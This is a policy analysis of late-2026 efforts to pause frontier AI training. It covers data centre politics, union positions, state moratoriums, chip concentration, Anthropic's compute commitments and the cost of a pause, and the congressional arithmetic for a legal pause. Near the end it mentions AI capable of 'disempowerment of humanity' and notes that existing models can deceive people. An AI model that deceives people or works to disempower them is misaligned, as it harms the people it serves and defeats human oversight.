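The Osprey, the F-22 and the Super Collider all had builders or users who fought to keep them. Cheney had to overrule the Marine officers who knew the Osprey best, and Lockheed stopped fighting for the F-22 only after the Pentagon promised to protect the company's larger F-35 program. In 2026, by contrast, the chief scientists and chief executives of leading AI companies were saying that their own work was moving too fast, so a government that wanted to slow it could call them as witnesses.

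Their support has limits. The July statement asked for the ability to slow down later, and Amodei rejected a full pause. He also wrote that coordination would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A rule that slows every leading company equally would help preserve their ranking, so the current leaders would accept it much more easily than a rule that shrinks their business. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic's strategy depends on competing at the frontier. The company hopes to set an example of safe development for its rivals and has the most influence when it leads, so, like the Marines, it wants the program to continue.

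The builders' requests probably weaken resistance to a slowdown required by law, especially a short one that covers everyone. They also show how strong the competitive pressure is without such a law, since people who openly fear the result are still racing to produce it. Competitive pressure isn't needed to explain why the Osprey's supporters persisted, because they believed in their aircraft.

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest judging how serious the companies are by whether each publicly names the person who can stop a training run and says if anyone has used or tested that power. The 2026 pauses showed that someone at OpenAI and someone at Anthropic has that power, but neither company's announcement named who ordered the pause or approved the restart.

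## Data centers: jobs, unions and local opposition

In July 2026 OpenAI endorsed a call for tools that could slow AI development. By late September it was backing a campaign to prevent halts on building data centers, the warehouses of computers that train AI models and run them for users. Data centers bring construction work to many states, much as the Osprey aircraft brought factory work, and construction unions have joined the companies in defending them. Even so, New York, Texas and Pennsylvania put new restrictions on data centers that summer. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania had been promoting the industry a year earlier.

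### Where the work is

OpenAI's building program, Stargate, had more than $400 billion in planned investment in 2025. Thirty states submitted over 300 proposals for new sites, and OpenAI and its partners, Oracle and SoftBank, chose five, according to Construction Today's *OpenAI's Stargate expansion fuels a new era in US AI infrastructure*. States were competing for the work before the companies needed their votes, but at least 25 of the 30 won nothing in that round.

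Developers plan to build many data centers in Texas. By August 2026 they had asked to connect more than 1,800 projects, about 90 percent of them data centers, to the grid that serves most of the state. The grid's operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas, planned to study 250 to 300 of them first. Cobler (2026), in *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*, reports that this first group alone would need about 200 gigawatts, more than twice the grid's record demand. Many of these projects will probably never open. New York's entire queue held nearly 12 gigawatts of data center requests in May, according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center*.

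Suppliers extend the industry's reach well beyond the places where data centers are built. Axios' *AI Infrastructure Coalition launches to push pro-AI policies* (2025) lists members of an earlier lobbying group, including the network equipment maker Cisco, the glass and optical fiber maker Corning, and several power companies. Four of the power companies (Duke Energy, Entergy, PG&E and the parent of Arizona's largest utility) together serve customers in about a dozen states. A member of Congress whose district has no data center may still hear from a local utility that wants to sell electricity to one.

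### Building jobs and permanent jobs

Stargate's backers expected the new sites to create over 25,000 onsite jobs. One data center in Michigan was to bring 2,500 construction jobs, according to *North America's Building Trades Unions Announce Data Center Agreement*. But most construction workers leave when the building is finished, and a much smaller staff of technicians, guards and maintenance workers takes over.

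Suppose a data center employs 2,500 builders for two years and then 200 permanent staff for 20 years. Construction provides 5,000 years of work and operation provides 4,000, so the totals are similar. But the political effect differs, because 2,500 people depend on the project during construction and only 200 depend on it afterwards. A weapons factory keeps far more of its workforce. The Osprey production line, for example, will have run for about three decades by the time it closes.

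This difference changes which kind of restraint workers would resist. If the Pentagon refuses to expand an aircraft order, the factory continues at its usual rate and nobody has to lose a job. Construction workers depend on expansion, so if the country kept its existing data centers but built no more, they would have to find other work, while the people who operate the centers could stay.

Unions would have a lot of work to replace in some markets, where their officials report that data centers provide 40 to 50 percent of members' working hours, according to Construction Owners' *Data center boom fuels union growth*. Mark McManus, who leads the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, says its members work on more than 90 percent of US data center projects, counting any project that employs at least some of them (Fortune, 2026). In the same Fortune article, an association of contractors suggested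 that unions supply roughly a third of the labor on data centers, as they do in commercial construction generally.

### The campaign for building

The American Infrastructure Alliance launched on September 28, 2026, with several million dollars. Its corporate backers are OpenAI, SoftBank, the investment firm Blackstone and QTS, a data center operator that Blackstone owns. Five unions joined them, representing electricians, plumbers, ironworkers, sheet metal workers and insulation workers. *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the alliance wants to help state and local officials write standards for data centers in 2027 and hopes to head off moratoriums in return.

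The alliance is starting in Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa, Pennsylvania, Indiana and South Carolina. Those states have 104 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives, but the alliance is aiming mainly at governors, state legislators and local officials, who control most of the permits. In one of its first advertisements, it appealed directly to Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, to protect the state and keep building.

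Another group, Build American AI, had about $50 million in cash and began its own data center campaign in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). The group has ties to Leading the Future, a political committee that supports pro-AI candidates.

Technology companies had been courting the unions for some time. Fox Business' *Meta taps skilled trades workers to power America's AI infrastructure boom* describes a training partnership between Meta and NABTU, a federation of 14 construction unions with more than 3.2 million members in the United States and Canada. NABTU also announced an agreement with OpenAI that covers training, policy development and "project entitlement", meaning the approvals a developer needs before building.

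The unions have already affected legislation. Cathy Kipp, a Democratic state senator in Colorado, said her data center bill was "never going to get through without labor support". She added an incentive to win that support, but the unions still opposed the bill, according to E&E News' *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*. Electricians and plumbers can also testify at town meetings as neighbors, which a Blackstone executive usually cannot. The Osprey's contractors relied on unions in a similar way.

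### Why the unions disagree

Unlike the Osprey, AI might threaten the jobs of the union members who support it. The Teamsters, who represent many drivers, want to keep driverless taxis and trucks off the road unless a human safety operator is aboard. The president of the auto workers' union has criticized companies for using technology to cut jobs. *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) adds that the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, is asking states to restrict the use of AI to monitor workers or to make health care decisions without human oversight.

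None of these demands would stop a company from training a more capable model. At its convention in June 2026, the AFL-CIO acknowledged that AI could harm workers but approved of "responsible data center growth" with union labor. The federation includes construction workers and people whose jobs AI may take, so it has good reason to seek limits on how employers use AI without opposing data center construction.

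Stephen Lerner, who has organized workers for five decades, argues in Portside's *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026) that the building unions are making a mistake. He warns that a short boom could end in a long slump and that large projects can weaken unions elsewhere. When Washington built its subway in the 1970s and 1980s, he writes, the project absorbed the unionized workers, and nonunion contractors took over more of the ordinary jobs. He puts union membership in the building trades at 11 percent today, much lower than the contractors' estimate for data centers, probably because his figure covers a broader range of construction.

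McManus takes the opposite view, telling the Associated Press that the companies are "not stopping because of organized labor", so refusing the work would only give it to others. He may be right about the supply of labor, but the Colorado bill suggests that unions have more influence over permission to build. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) argues that public opposition puts unions in a good position to make demands about safety, job protection and how companies share their profits. A union that made AI safety a condition of its support could slow a project without opposing construction in principle.

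### What the states halted

| Measure | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York, July 14 | State environmental permits for data centers able to use 50 megawatts or more | Due to last until the state completes an environmental study, around mid-2027 |
| Texas, August 3 | New data center connections to the ERCOT grid | First projects expected to wait until at least mid-December |
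| Texas, September 21 | State environmental permits for data centers | Ended in mid-November |
| Pennsylvania, August | Tighter rules for development, with no general halt | An executive order, which a governor can change |
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, March | All new data center construction in the country, until AI safeguards exist | Not law |

New York was the first state to impose such a halt. Governor Kathy Hochul expected it to last about a year, but her order has no fixed end date (Foley, *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting*, 2026). It exempts data centers that mainly serve manufacturing, medical care or education, among other uses. Projects that already had all their permits could go ahead (Thibault, *New York contractors decry state’s data center moratorium, the nation’s first*, 2026). In June, the state legislature had passed a stricter one-year halt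 for data centers of 20 megawatts or more, but RCBizJournal expected Hochul to veto it after issuing her own order.

Abbott's August order in Texas was narrower than it sounded. It barred ERCOT from approving data center connections until ERCOT had audited the projects' owners, tax breaks, and electricity and water use. ERCOT had already planned to check the same 250 to 300 projects, so the order mostly made those checks happen sooner and added questions. *Texas Grid Audit Pauses New Data Center Approvals Across ERCOT* (Bavto, 2026) notes that construction remained legal and that existing data centers were not automatically affected. Many other planned projects also fell outside the order, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026).

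In September Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits as well, writing that "Texans must come first" (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*). But two advocacy groups found 35 permitting actions in the following weeks (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*). The agency's automated filing system had kept clearing some construction permits. Officials suspended those permits, shut the system down and made applicants submit paper forms. A governor's order can therefore take weeks to work when software approves applications by default.

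The agency resumed normal reviews after Abbott's office told it on November 13 that ERCOT had finished collecting information on community effects. ERCOT was not due to report its findings until December 10, so permitting restarted before the public could see them. Ten days before the notice, Abbott had lost his reelection to Gina Hinojosa, who promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passes new laws, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). A separate order halted grid connections, and Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* reported that the first large group of projects would not move forward until mid-December.

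Dozens of local data center moratoriums also passed around the country on election day in November, according to *How BAAJA Would Benefit AI Data Centers* (Brown, 2026). Brown works for the Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence, and does not say how large the moratoriums are or how long they last. A moratorium would make little difference in a county where no developer had chosen to build.

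Imposing these halts was easier than canceling a weapon because a data center needs official permission before it can open, so a project without permits waits if the regulator does nothing. Once a project has its permits and grid connection, it goes ahead unless someone finds legal grounds to stop it.

### When a wide spread creates opponents

Spreading a weapon's suppliers across many congressional districts gives each a few jobs, and the cost is part of the federal budget, where voters don't see it separately. Data centers can instead bring jobs to a few districts while visibly raising electricity bills in many. Suppose a regional grid serves 40 districts, five of which get a data center, and the new power plants and lines to supply them add $4 to every household's monthly bill. Residents of the other 35 districts pay more and gain no jobs. Adding data centers in five more districts might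 win some support there, but it could also raise bills again in all 40.

In Texas, Democrats and Republicans both fought data centers that they feared would destabilize the grid, use scarce water or bring pollution from new gas-fired generators. Tax revenue could compensate the neighbors, but local governments often waive the taxes to attract the project. The Gilmer Mirror reported in a headline that Texas cities and counties had forgone $1 billion in local taxes on data centers in exchange for minimal job guarantees.

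Polling by the American Infrastructure Alliance found that 67 percent of respondents in Ohio had an unfavorable opinion of data centers and 18 percent a favorable one. It also found that more people were favorable than unfavorable when companies promised to keep electricity cheap, create jobs and pay taxes. The alliance has an interest in the second result, and people may be less forgiving if companies don't keep those promises. Still, it suggests that much of the opposition is to the terms on which companies build. In June, before he imposed any halt, Abbott ordered regulators to make data centers pay the full cost of the electrical equipment they need.

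If companies do pay those costs, many opponents of data centers may lose interest, even if the models running in them are dangerous. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have tried to join local opposition with concern about AI safety through a bill that would halt construction until AI safeguards are in place. A coalition of people worried about human extinction and people worried about their well water could be large. It would also be fragile, because a developer could satisfy those worried about water by installing a better cooling system.

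In 2026, politicians restricted data center investment even though it was spread over many states. Abbott had said in November 2025 that he wanted Texas to be an "epicenter of AI development", and Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, had celebrated a $20 billion investment by Amazon. Both changed course as public opposition grew. The Osprey and the F-22 offer little guidance on how politicians respond when both supporters and opponents are local, because members of Congress rarely faced voters who wanted an aircraft factory out of their district.

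### Stopping construction does not stop training

The New York and Texas orders did not stop companies from training new models in existing data centers. Suppose a company has 500,000 AI chips and cannot add any for a year. If training methods improve at even the low end of published estimates, those chips could do by the end of the year what 1.5 million would have done at the start. A construction halt would slow any growth beyond that, but the effect might take years to appear, because a data center that loses its permit today would not have opened for some time.

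A halt in one state can also push construction into another. With 30 states competing for Stargate sites, a developer refused by New York could try many others. Only a national halt would stop developers from building in another state, and they could still look for sites abroad.

A pause on training would not require anyone to stop building data centers. Companies could keep using them to run finished models for customers and add more as demand grew. Lawmakers could therefore offer construction unions an exemption for data center construction, much as Robert Gates protected the F-35 to win Lockheed's cooperation over the F-22. Workers might reasonably doubt the exemption's value, because investors are funding data centers partly in the hope of training better models and might cancel some projects during a long pause. The exemption would also weaken the pause, because companies would keep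 accumulating chips and could use them all for larger training runs the day the pause ended.

### Many suppliers, few chip factories

Stopping a weapon takes little enforcement, because the government is almost the only customer and can stop buying. Private companies buy AI chips, so a government that wanted to limit training would need some physical way to monitor and control them. This is easier because production is concentrated. Barnett notes that a small number of factories produce virtually all high-end AI chips, and that they depend on a handful of suppliers for high-bandwidth memory and for the machines that print the finest circuits. New ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature, so competitors are unlikely to appear suddenly.

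Builders, utilities and equipment makers in many states therefore have reasons to lobby for AI. Inspectors, however, could count new chips as they left a few factories and follow them to their buyers, instead of visiting all of these companies. Most of those factories are in Taiwan, so few members of Congress would be defending a chip plant at home, but the United States would need other governments to cooperate.

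Chips already in use are harder to track than new ones. Most of the world's AI computing power now sits in relatively few large data centers, and a site that draws as much electricity as a city is hard to hide. But smugglers could keep some chips out of official records, and governments that expected a ban might stockpile others. Developers might also learn to train one model across many small sites, each below the size that inspectors monitor. Barnett warns that once chips have spread widely, the spread may be effectively irreversible, so a tracking system would be easier to build while they are still concentrated.

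## The money committed to AI

By November 2026 Anthropic had promised to spend $900.9 billion by 2045, mostly on computing. It would still owe most of that money if it paused. Even so, a company like Anthropic could probably stop training for six months without running short of cash, as long as it kept selling access to its existing models. Stopping those sales too would cost far more. If only training stopped, shareholders would probably lose the most, because they bought their shares expecting profits that depend on better models.

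### Four kinds of money

AI spending falls into four kinds, and each resists a pause differently.

- Sunk costs are gone whether or not training stops. Big technology companies had spent more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure by July 2026, according to Morales (2026), in *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*. As with the Super Collider, that is no reason to continue.
- Committed costs, such as rent and chip orders, fall due even if the company trains nothing.
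- Expected profits are what investors think AI will earn. Nobody owes them this money, but share prices fall as soon as they expect less of it.
- Idle chips lose value because better ones keep appearing. If a $40,000 chip loses its value evenly over five years, leaving it idle for six months wastes $4,000.

Adding committed costs to the lost value of aging chips can count the same loss twice. A company that rents its chips still pays the rent during a pause, and the chips' owner uses that rent to cover their fall in value.

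### Three trillion dollars of promises

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October 2026, according to a Bloomberg count summarized by the Chinese technology site IT Home (2026). About $1.3 trillion of it is for leases and $1.9 trillion for other purchases, including equipment and energy. Alphabet's share exceeds $1 trillion, nearly eight times what it was a year earlier. Meta has promised more than $800 billion, almost half of it for data center leases that have not started and will run for up to 30 years.

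The total includes some spending that has little to do with AI, such as Meta's consumer devices and the fees Alphabet and Amazon pay for content. It leaves out debts and leases already in force, so it is only a rough guide to what the five companies owe.

Morales reported in July that big technology companies expected to spend about $745 billion on capital projects in 2026. Alphabet and Meta, two of the world's most profitable companies, now spend more cash on their operations and investments than they take in. Oracle, which reached that point before them, does not expect to return to positive cash flow until 2028 and wants suppliers and customers to pay more of the initial cost of new projects.

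A pause on training would affect these five companies less than the total suggests. They can use many of the same data centers to run finished models, and most of them also have large businesses in advertising, shopping or software. Anthropic, by contrast, earns nearly all its revenue from its models.

### Anthropic's contracts

Estimates of Anthropic's commitments rose quickly in 2026. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* gave the figure that critics cited most in late summer. In September, Reuters saw a confidential prospectus that listed at least $518 billion in commitments over a decade with six partners. The table uses the terms in KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, which carries the Reuters story.

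| Partner | Amount | Can Anthropic get out of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion | Largely not, except after a default |
| Google | At least $111.1 billion, to July 2033 | No; it must pay the difference if it uses less |
| Amazon | $110 billion, to April 2036 | No; similar terms to Google's |
| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion, to 2029 | Largely yes, with 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion, to May 2033 | Only if Microsoft seriously breaches the contract |
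| AMD | Over $20 billion | Not reported |

About 80 percent of the money was due whether or not Anthropic used the computers. A law against training would probably not release the company from these payments, because renting a computer would still be legal. Suppliers might agree to renegotiate after such a law, especially if they could find other customers.

The newest total for Anthropic's compute commitments is $900.9 billion, stretching to 2045 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). About three quarters of a slightly earlier total, $895.4 billion, was firmly committed, and the other $213.8 billion came with conditions or termination rights (Radar Digital, *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments*, 2026).

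These totals make a short pause look more expensive than it would be. Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and about half is due after 2030. About 4 percent of the total would come due during a six-month pause in the first year.

Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic had to arrange computing capacity years before it knew how much revenue that capacity would bring in. Anthropic would lose customers to rivals if it arranged too little and might be unable to pay if it arranged too much. He said it planned around a cautious scenario, with about a 10 percent chance that growth would be worse. That leaves some room for a pause, unless the pause reduced revenue below the level in that scenario.

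Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that this capital "bets on speed" and prevents companies from slowing down. The known contract terms only partly support this claim. They oblige Anthropic to pay for computers, not to train new models on them, so suppliers could accept a pause as long as Anthropic kept enough revenue to pay. Investors who want Anthropic to grow have a stronger reason to object.

### What a six-month halt would cost

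Suppose a company earns $34 billion in six months. Over the same period, it owes a fixed $20 billion for computing and spends $9 billion on staff and other costs. These figures are close to twice Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 in Sacra's *Anthropic*, excluding stock awards and other non-cash costs.

The cost also depends on how the company divides its computing. Most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). The example assumes that two thirds goes to training and research and one third to inference, and that sales of existing models hold steady.

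| Six months, in billions of dollars | No pause | Training and research halted | Inference halted too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 34 | 34 | 0 |
| Fixed computing payments | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Staff and other costs | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Cash gained or lost | +5 | +5 | −29 |
| Computing paid for but idle | 0 | 13 | 20 |

Halting training leaves $13 billion of computing idle but doesn't change the company's cash position, because it owes that money either way. The company does lose whatever the training would have produced, such as a better model to sell the following year. Halting inference as well makes the company $34 billion worse off, because it loses the revenue and still has to pay its bills.

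The split between training and inference barely changes the result. The research group Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and training and $2.7 billion on inference, or about 60 and 40 percent of the total. With that split, a training halt would idle $12 billion of computing instead of $13 billion.

How a pause defines "training" matters far more. Most research computing goes to experiments, and only a small share goes to the final run that produces a finished model. Epoch AI put that share at about 12 percent for the Chinese company MiniMax, excluding its video models, and found this similar to OpenAI's ratio. If a pause stopped only final runs and the same ratio applied, it would idle about $1.6 billion of computing in the example.

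Anthropic might even save money during a training halt. It was so short of capacity in the third quarter that it bought $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. Sacra reports that this was the main reason its profit margin fell. Chips freed from training could have replaced some of that computing. Anthropic could also rent out spare chips, as SpaceX already does to Anthropic and Google. There are many other possible customers, since the five leading AI developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But if every developer halted at once, the extra chips on the market would push rental prices down.

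### When the example gets worse

A company that paused alone could lose customers to rivals with newer models. In the example, losing 15 percent of revenue would wipe out the $5 billion surplus. Anthropic gets 79 percent of its revenue from customers who pay for what they use. Sacra notes that many companies use both Anthropic and OpenAI and shift work between them as new models appear. The risk would be much smaller if rivals stopped training too.

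Rising bills are a bigger problem. If the $70.7 billion that Anthropic owes for the year after September were spread evenly, it would pay about $35 billion over six months instead of $20 billion. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's sales had reached an annual rate of $80 billion by the end of October. If a pause froze sales at that level and other costs stayed the same, Anthropic would lose about $4 billion in six months. If it also had to stop inference, it would lose about $44 billion.

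Anthropic could pay for either. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before its stock market listing brought in more. Without any sales, that would last about 18 months at this rate of spending. A smaller company, or one that had borrowed more, might fail much sooner.

Even in the better case, the company depends on growth. It can afford a pause because it has savings, but it signed its contracts expecting to sell much more each year. A freeze lasting several years would therefore be much harder to survive than six months without training, even if no customers left.

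### What shareholders have bought

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. It raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering ever, passing the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares closed 17 percent above the offer price on a day when US stock indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). Altman had said in September that OpenAI would not go public that year, citing concerns about safety.

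Sacra values Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, roughly 19 times its annual rate of sales in October. At that price, investors are paying mostly for future growth. If a pause delayed all of the company's future profits by six months, and investors discounted them by 10 percent a year, the company would be worth about 5 percent less, a loss of some $70 billion. That is more than five times the cost of the idle computing in the example. For a training pause, this is an overestimate, since the company would keep earning money from its existing models.

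Investors could lose much more if they took a short pause as a sign of a longer one. Anthropic plans to have AI help build better AI and has told investors that it will lose to rivals if it fails at this, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A pause on that kind of research would threaten the main reason to own the shares.

Shareholders cannot easily force Anthropic to resume training. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company controlled by Anthropic's founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic can choose most of the directors. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also weigh shareholders' returns against the interests of people its work affects. The founders could therefore defend a costly pause more easily than the managers of an ordinary company.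 But they are shareholders too, and a falling share price makes it harder to raise money and pay staff in stock.

### Lenders, landlords and power companies

Lenders do not share in a company's growth, so they mainly need it to keep making its debt payments. A pause that leaves sales intact is less of a threat to lenders than to shareholders, though lenders would still worry about the chips' value.

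In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging about $36 billion of debt to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. A separate company would own the chips and repay the lenders from Anthropic's rent. If Anthropic stopped paying, the lenders would be left with aging chips, so for most of the debt, Broadcom was to cover part of any shortfall in the chips' value. It is unclear whether the deal closed on those terms. If it did, a severe pause could cause losses at companies that don't train AI models.

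Some suppliers have also invested in Anthropic. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that Amazon invested $8 billion through convertible notes between 2023 and 2025 and can invest up to $5 billion more. AMD has agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock. If a pause weakened Anthropic, these companies could lose both a customer and part of their investment. They would also have a reason to give Anthropic time to pay.

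Landlords face the greatest risk on buildings designed for one tenant. If the tenant fails, the landlord has to find another company that needs as much power in the same place. Power companies face a similar problem, because they build plants and lines that take decades to pay off. If a data center's owner has agreed to a minimum payment, the owner owes it even if the data center uses less electricity. Otherwise, the power company's investors or other customers may bear the loss. In either case, stopping inference would do more immediate damage than stopping training, because it would remove the revenue that pays rent and electricity bills.

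### Savers and the wider economy

Many people own AI shares without choosing them, through pension plans and funds that buy the whole market. Others buy them directly. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that Anthropic set aside up to 20 percent of the shares in its listing for individual investors. Some funds had invested before the listing, including one that held about 18 percent of its assets in Anthropic.

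Axios reported in the summer of 2026 that roughly 40 percent of the stock market was tied to AI and that a third of US wealth, a record, depended on the same shares. The one-third figure looks too high for AI alone and may cover shares of all kinds. If so, AI-related shares make up 40 percent of that third, or about 13 percent of US wealth. Even that wealth would not disappear in a pause, since the largest companies earned big profits before the AI boom.

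AI spending affects economic growth according to how fast it rises, not only how large it is. Tom's Hardware put capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at about $410 billion in 2025. If it reaches $745 billion in 2026, the increase will equal about 1 percent of the US economy, but it will add less than that to US growth because the companies import many of the chips and build some of the data centers abroad. If spending then stayed at $745 billion for another year, it would add nothing to growth, even if the companies canceled no projects.

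Even a pause that only slowed data center construction could therefore show up in national growth figures within months. Voters who own no AI shares and have no data center nearby might then press politicians to end it. A pause on training would have this effect only if companies responded by building less.

### The 2025 dispute over government guarantees

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said at a Wall Street Journal conference that government backing could help the company finance its chips. When the government guarantees a loan, taxpayers repay the lender if the borrower can't, so the lender accepts a lower interest rate. On a $10 billion loan, cutting the rate from 9 percent to 5 percent would save the borrower $400 million a year.

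The remark caused a backlash, and Friar said within hours that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout and said that other companies would replace any that failed. Altman wrote that OpenAI did not have or want guarantees for its data centers, although it had discussed them for American chip factories. He put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years.

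A guarantee would have given the government a financial reason to avoid a pause. If officials had ordered OpenAI to stop and it had then defaulted, taxpayers would have had to repay the lenders. Sacks's position leaves the government freer to order a pause, provided investors believe him. Investors may still expect a rescue if a failure threatens banks or pension savings.

In September 2026, Amodei told an interviewer that "the government and the public need to have a stake" in AI. Owning shares would expose the public to losses if development were paused. But the shares could come with votes or board seats, which would give the government some say over whether training continued.

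### Would a slowdown suit the companies?

Some critics think the companies want a slowdown because they cannot afford the race. Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggest in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* that heavy spending by Anthropic and OpenAI could be the real motive behind their safety warnings. They call the companies' plans to coordinate "cartelization" and read Amodei's remark about a public stake as a request for taxpayers' money.

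A joint limit could save AI companies money. Epoch AI reports in *The finances of AI* that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. It also reports that OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. Much of this growth serves paying customers, but some of it helps each company keep up with its rivals. If two companies each spent $27 billion a year on training and research, a rule limiting both to $15 billion would save each of them $12 billion a year without putting either behind the other.

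Existing contracts would delay those savings. A company that has promised to pay for computers until 2033 must keep paying even if its rival agrees to train less. It would benefit mainly by signing fewer new contracts and by using the computers it already rents to serve more customers. A limit would therefore be most attractive to a company that expected to need far more computing and had not yet agreed to buy it.

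Judging by its accounts, Anthropic does not seem to need relief urgently. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Investors then gave it another record sum two months after Amodei called for a slowdown. But its cash is small compared with its $900.9 billion of commitments, so Anthropic could still come under strain if its sales stopped growing.

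Altman's decision to delay OpenAI's listing is harder to interpret. It counts against the critics' theory, because a company that urgently needed cash would have a strong reason to sell shares. But such a company would also have a reason to avoid showing investors its accounts.

Mowshowitz also concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow down alone, apart from letting outside evaluators in. This fits both explanations, because a company that mainly wants to save money would prefer a joint limit, and so would one that fears dangerous AI but thinks stopping alone would achieve little. A better test would be whether the companies support limits that would weaken their competitive position, such as a pause long enough for smaller rivals to catch up.

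## The fight in Washington over a legal pause

The Osprey's supporters had to win money from Congress every year, but supporters of AI development only have to stop Congress from passing a law. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and many of them want to regulate AI. They will still need Republican votes to end debate in the Senate, and many more to override a veto by Donald Trump. Trump describes AI as a race with China, and that race is also the most common argument against a pause.

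### How many votes a pause needs

The new Congress takes office on January 3, 2027. Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, counting two independents, and about 259 House seats, according to Stevenson in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?* The table assumes every member votes and Democrats stay united.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic votes | Republicans needed | Votes that can block it |
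|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 | 218 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 | 41 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 | 34 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 | 146 |

Trump's position therefore matters more than anyone else's. If he supported a pause, its backers would need votes from four Republican senators, and some would probably follow him. If he vetoed it, they would need 42 Republican votes across the two chambers.

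Winning over more than four Republican senators may be easier than it looks. Sarah Binder, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution, told Stevenson that few senators are near the political center, so a bill that could win four Republicans might attract a dozen or more. A dozen Republican votes would be enough to override a veto in the Senate, but not in the House. Binder also expected such a bill to end up far from what Democrats first wanted, which might mean safety tests instead of a pause.

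Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute said coalitions large enough to override Trump had become conceivable, particularly on proposals to return power from the president to Congress. A law limiting sudden orders like the one that withdrew Anthropic's models in June might count as such a proposal, but a pause run by a new federal agency would not.

*The new battle for Congress* (Lotz, 2026) notes that Congress overrode Trump's veto in 2021 to pass the annual defense act, which members of both parties wanted. Supporters of a pause could attach it to a similar bill, much as senators attached the 1992 halt on nuclear testing to an energy spending bill. A president who objected to the pause would have to reject the rest of the bill to block it. Trump could also let a bill become law by leaving it unsigned for ten days.

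Democrats can do less without Republicans. A direct ban on training probably wouldn't qualify for budget reconciliation, which avoids the Senate's 60-vote hurdle. Even if it did, or if Democrats ended the filibuster, Trump could veto the bill. Democratic committee chairs will be able to summon AI executives and demand documents on their own, which could build support for a law but couldn't stop a training run.

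If a pause became law, the advantage would shift to its supporters, because opponents would have to get a repeal through both chambers and past the president. If the pause had an end date, though, opponents could wait for it to expire.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the strictest of the main proposals on September 23, 2026. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet department is running and has written safety rules.

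*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as either AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks or AI able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". A system that someone could easily modify to reach human-level abilities would also count. People who evade the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves them.

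The bill would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear weapons, deceive people or modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar said the bill would not pause all AI. But existing models can deceive people, so a strict reading might cover products that millions of people use. Including those products would make the pause much more expensive and give ordinary users a reason to oppose it.

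The pause has no fixed length. If Congress failed to fund the new department, or the Senate refused to confirm its leader, the pause would continue, so delay would work against the companies. But a president who disliked the pause could nominate a leader willing to write weak rules quickly, much as defense secretaries have saved weapons programs by certifying them under the Nunn-McCurdy Act.

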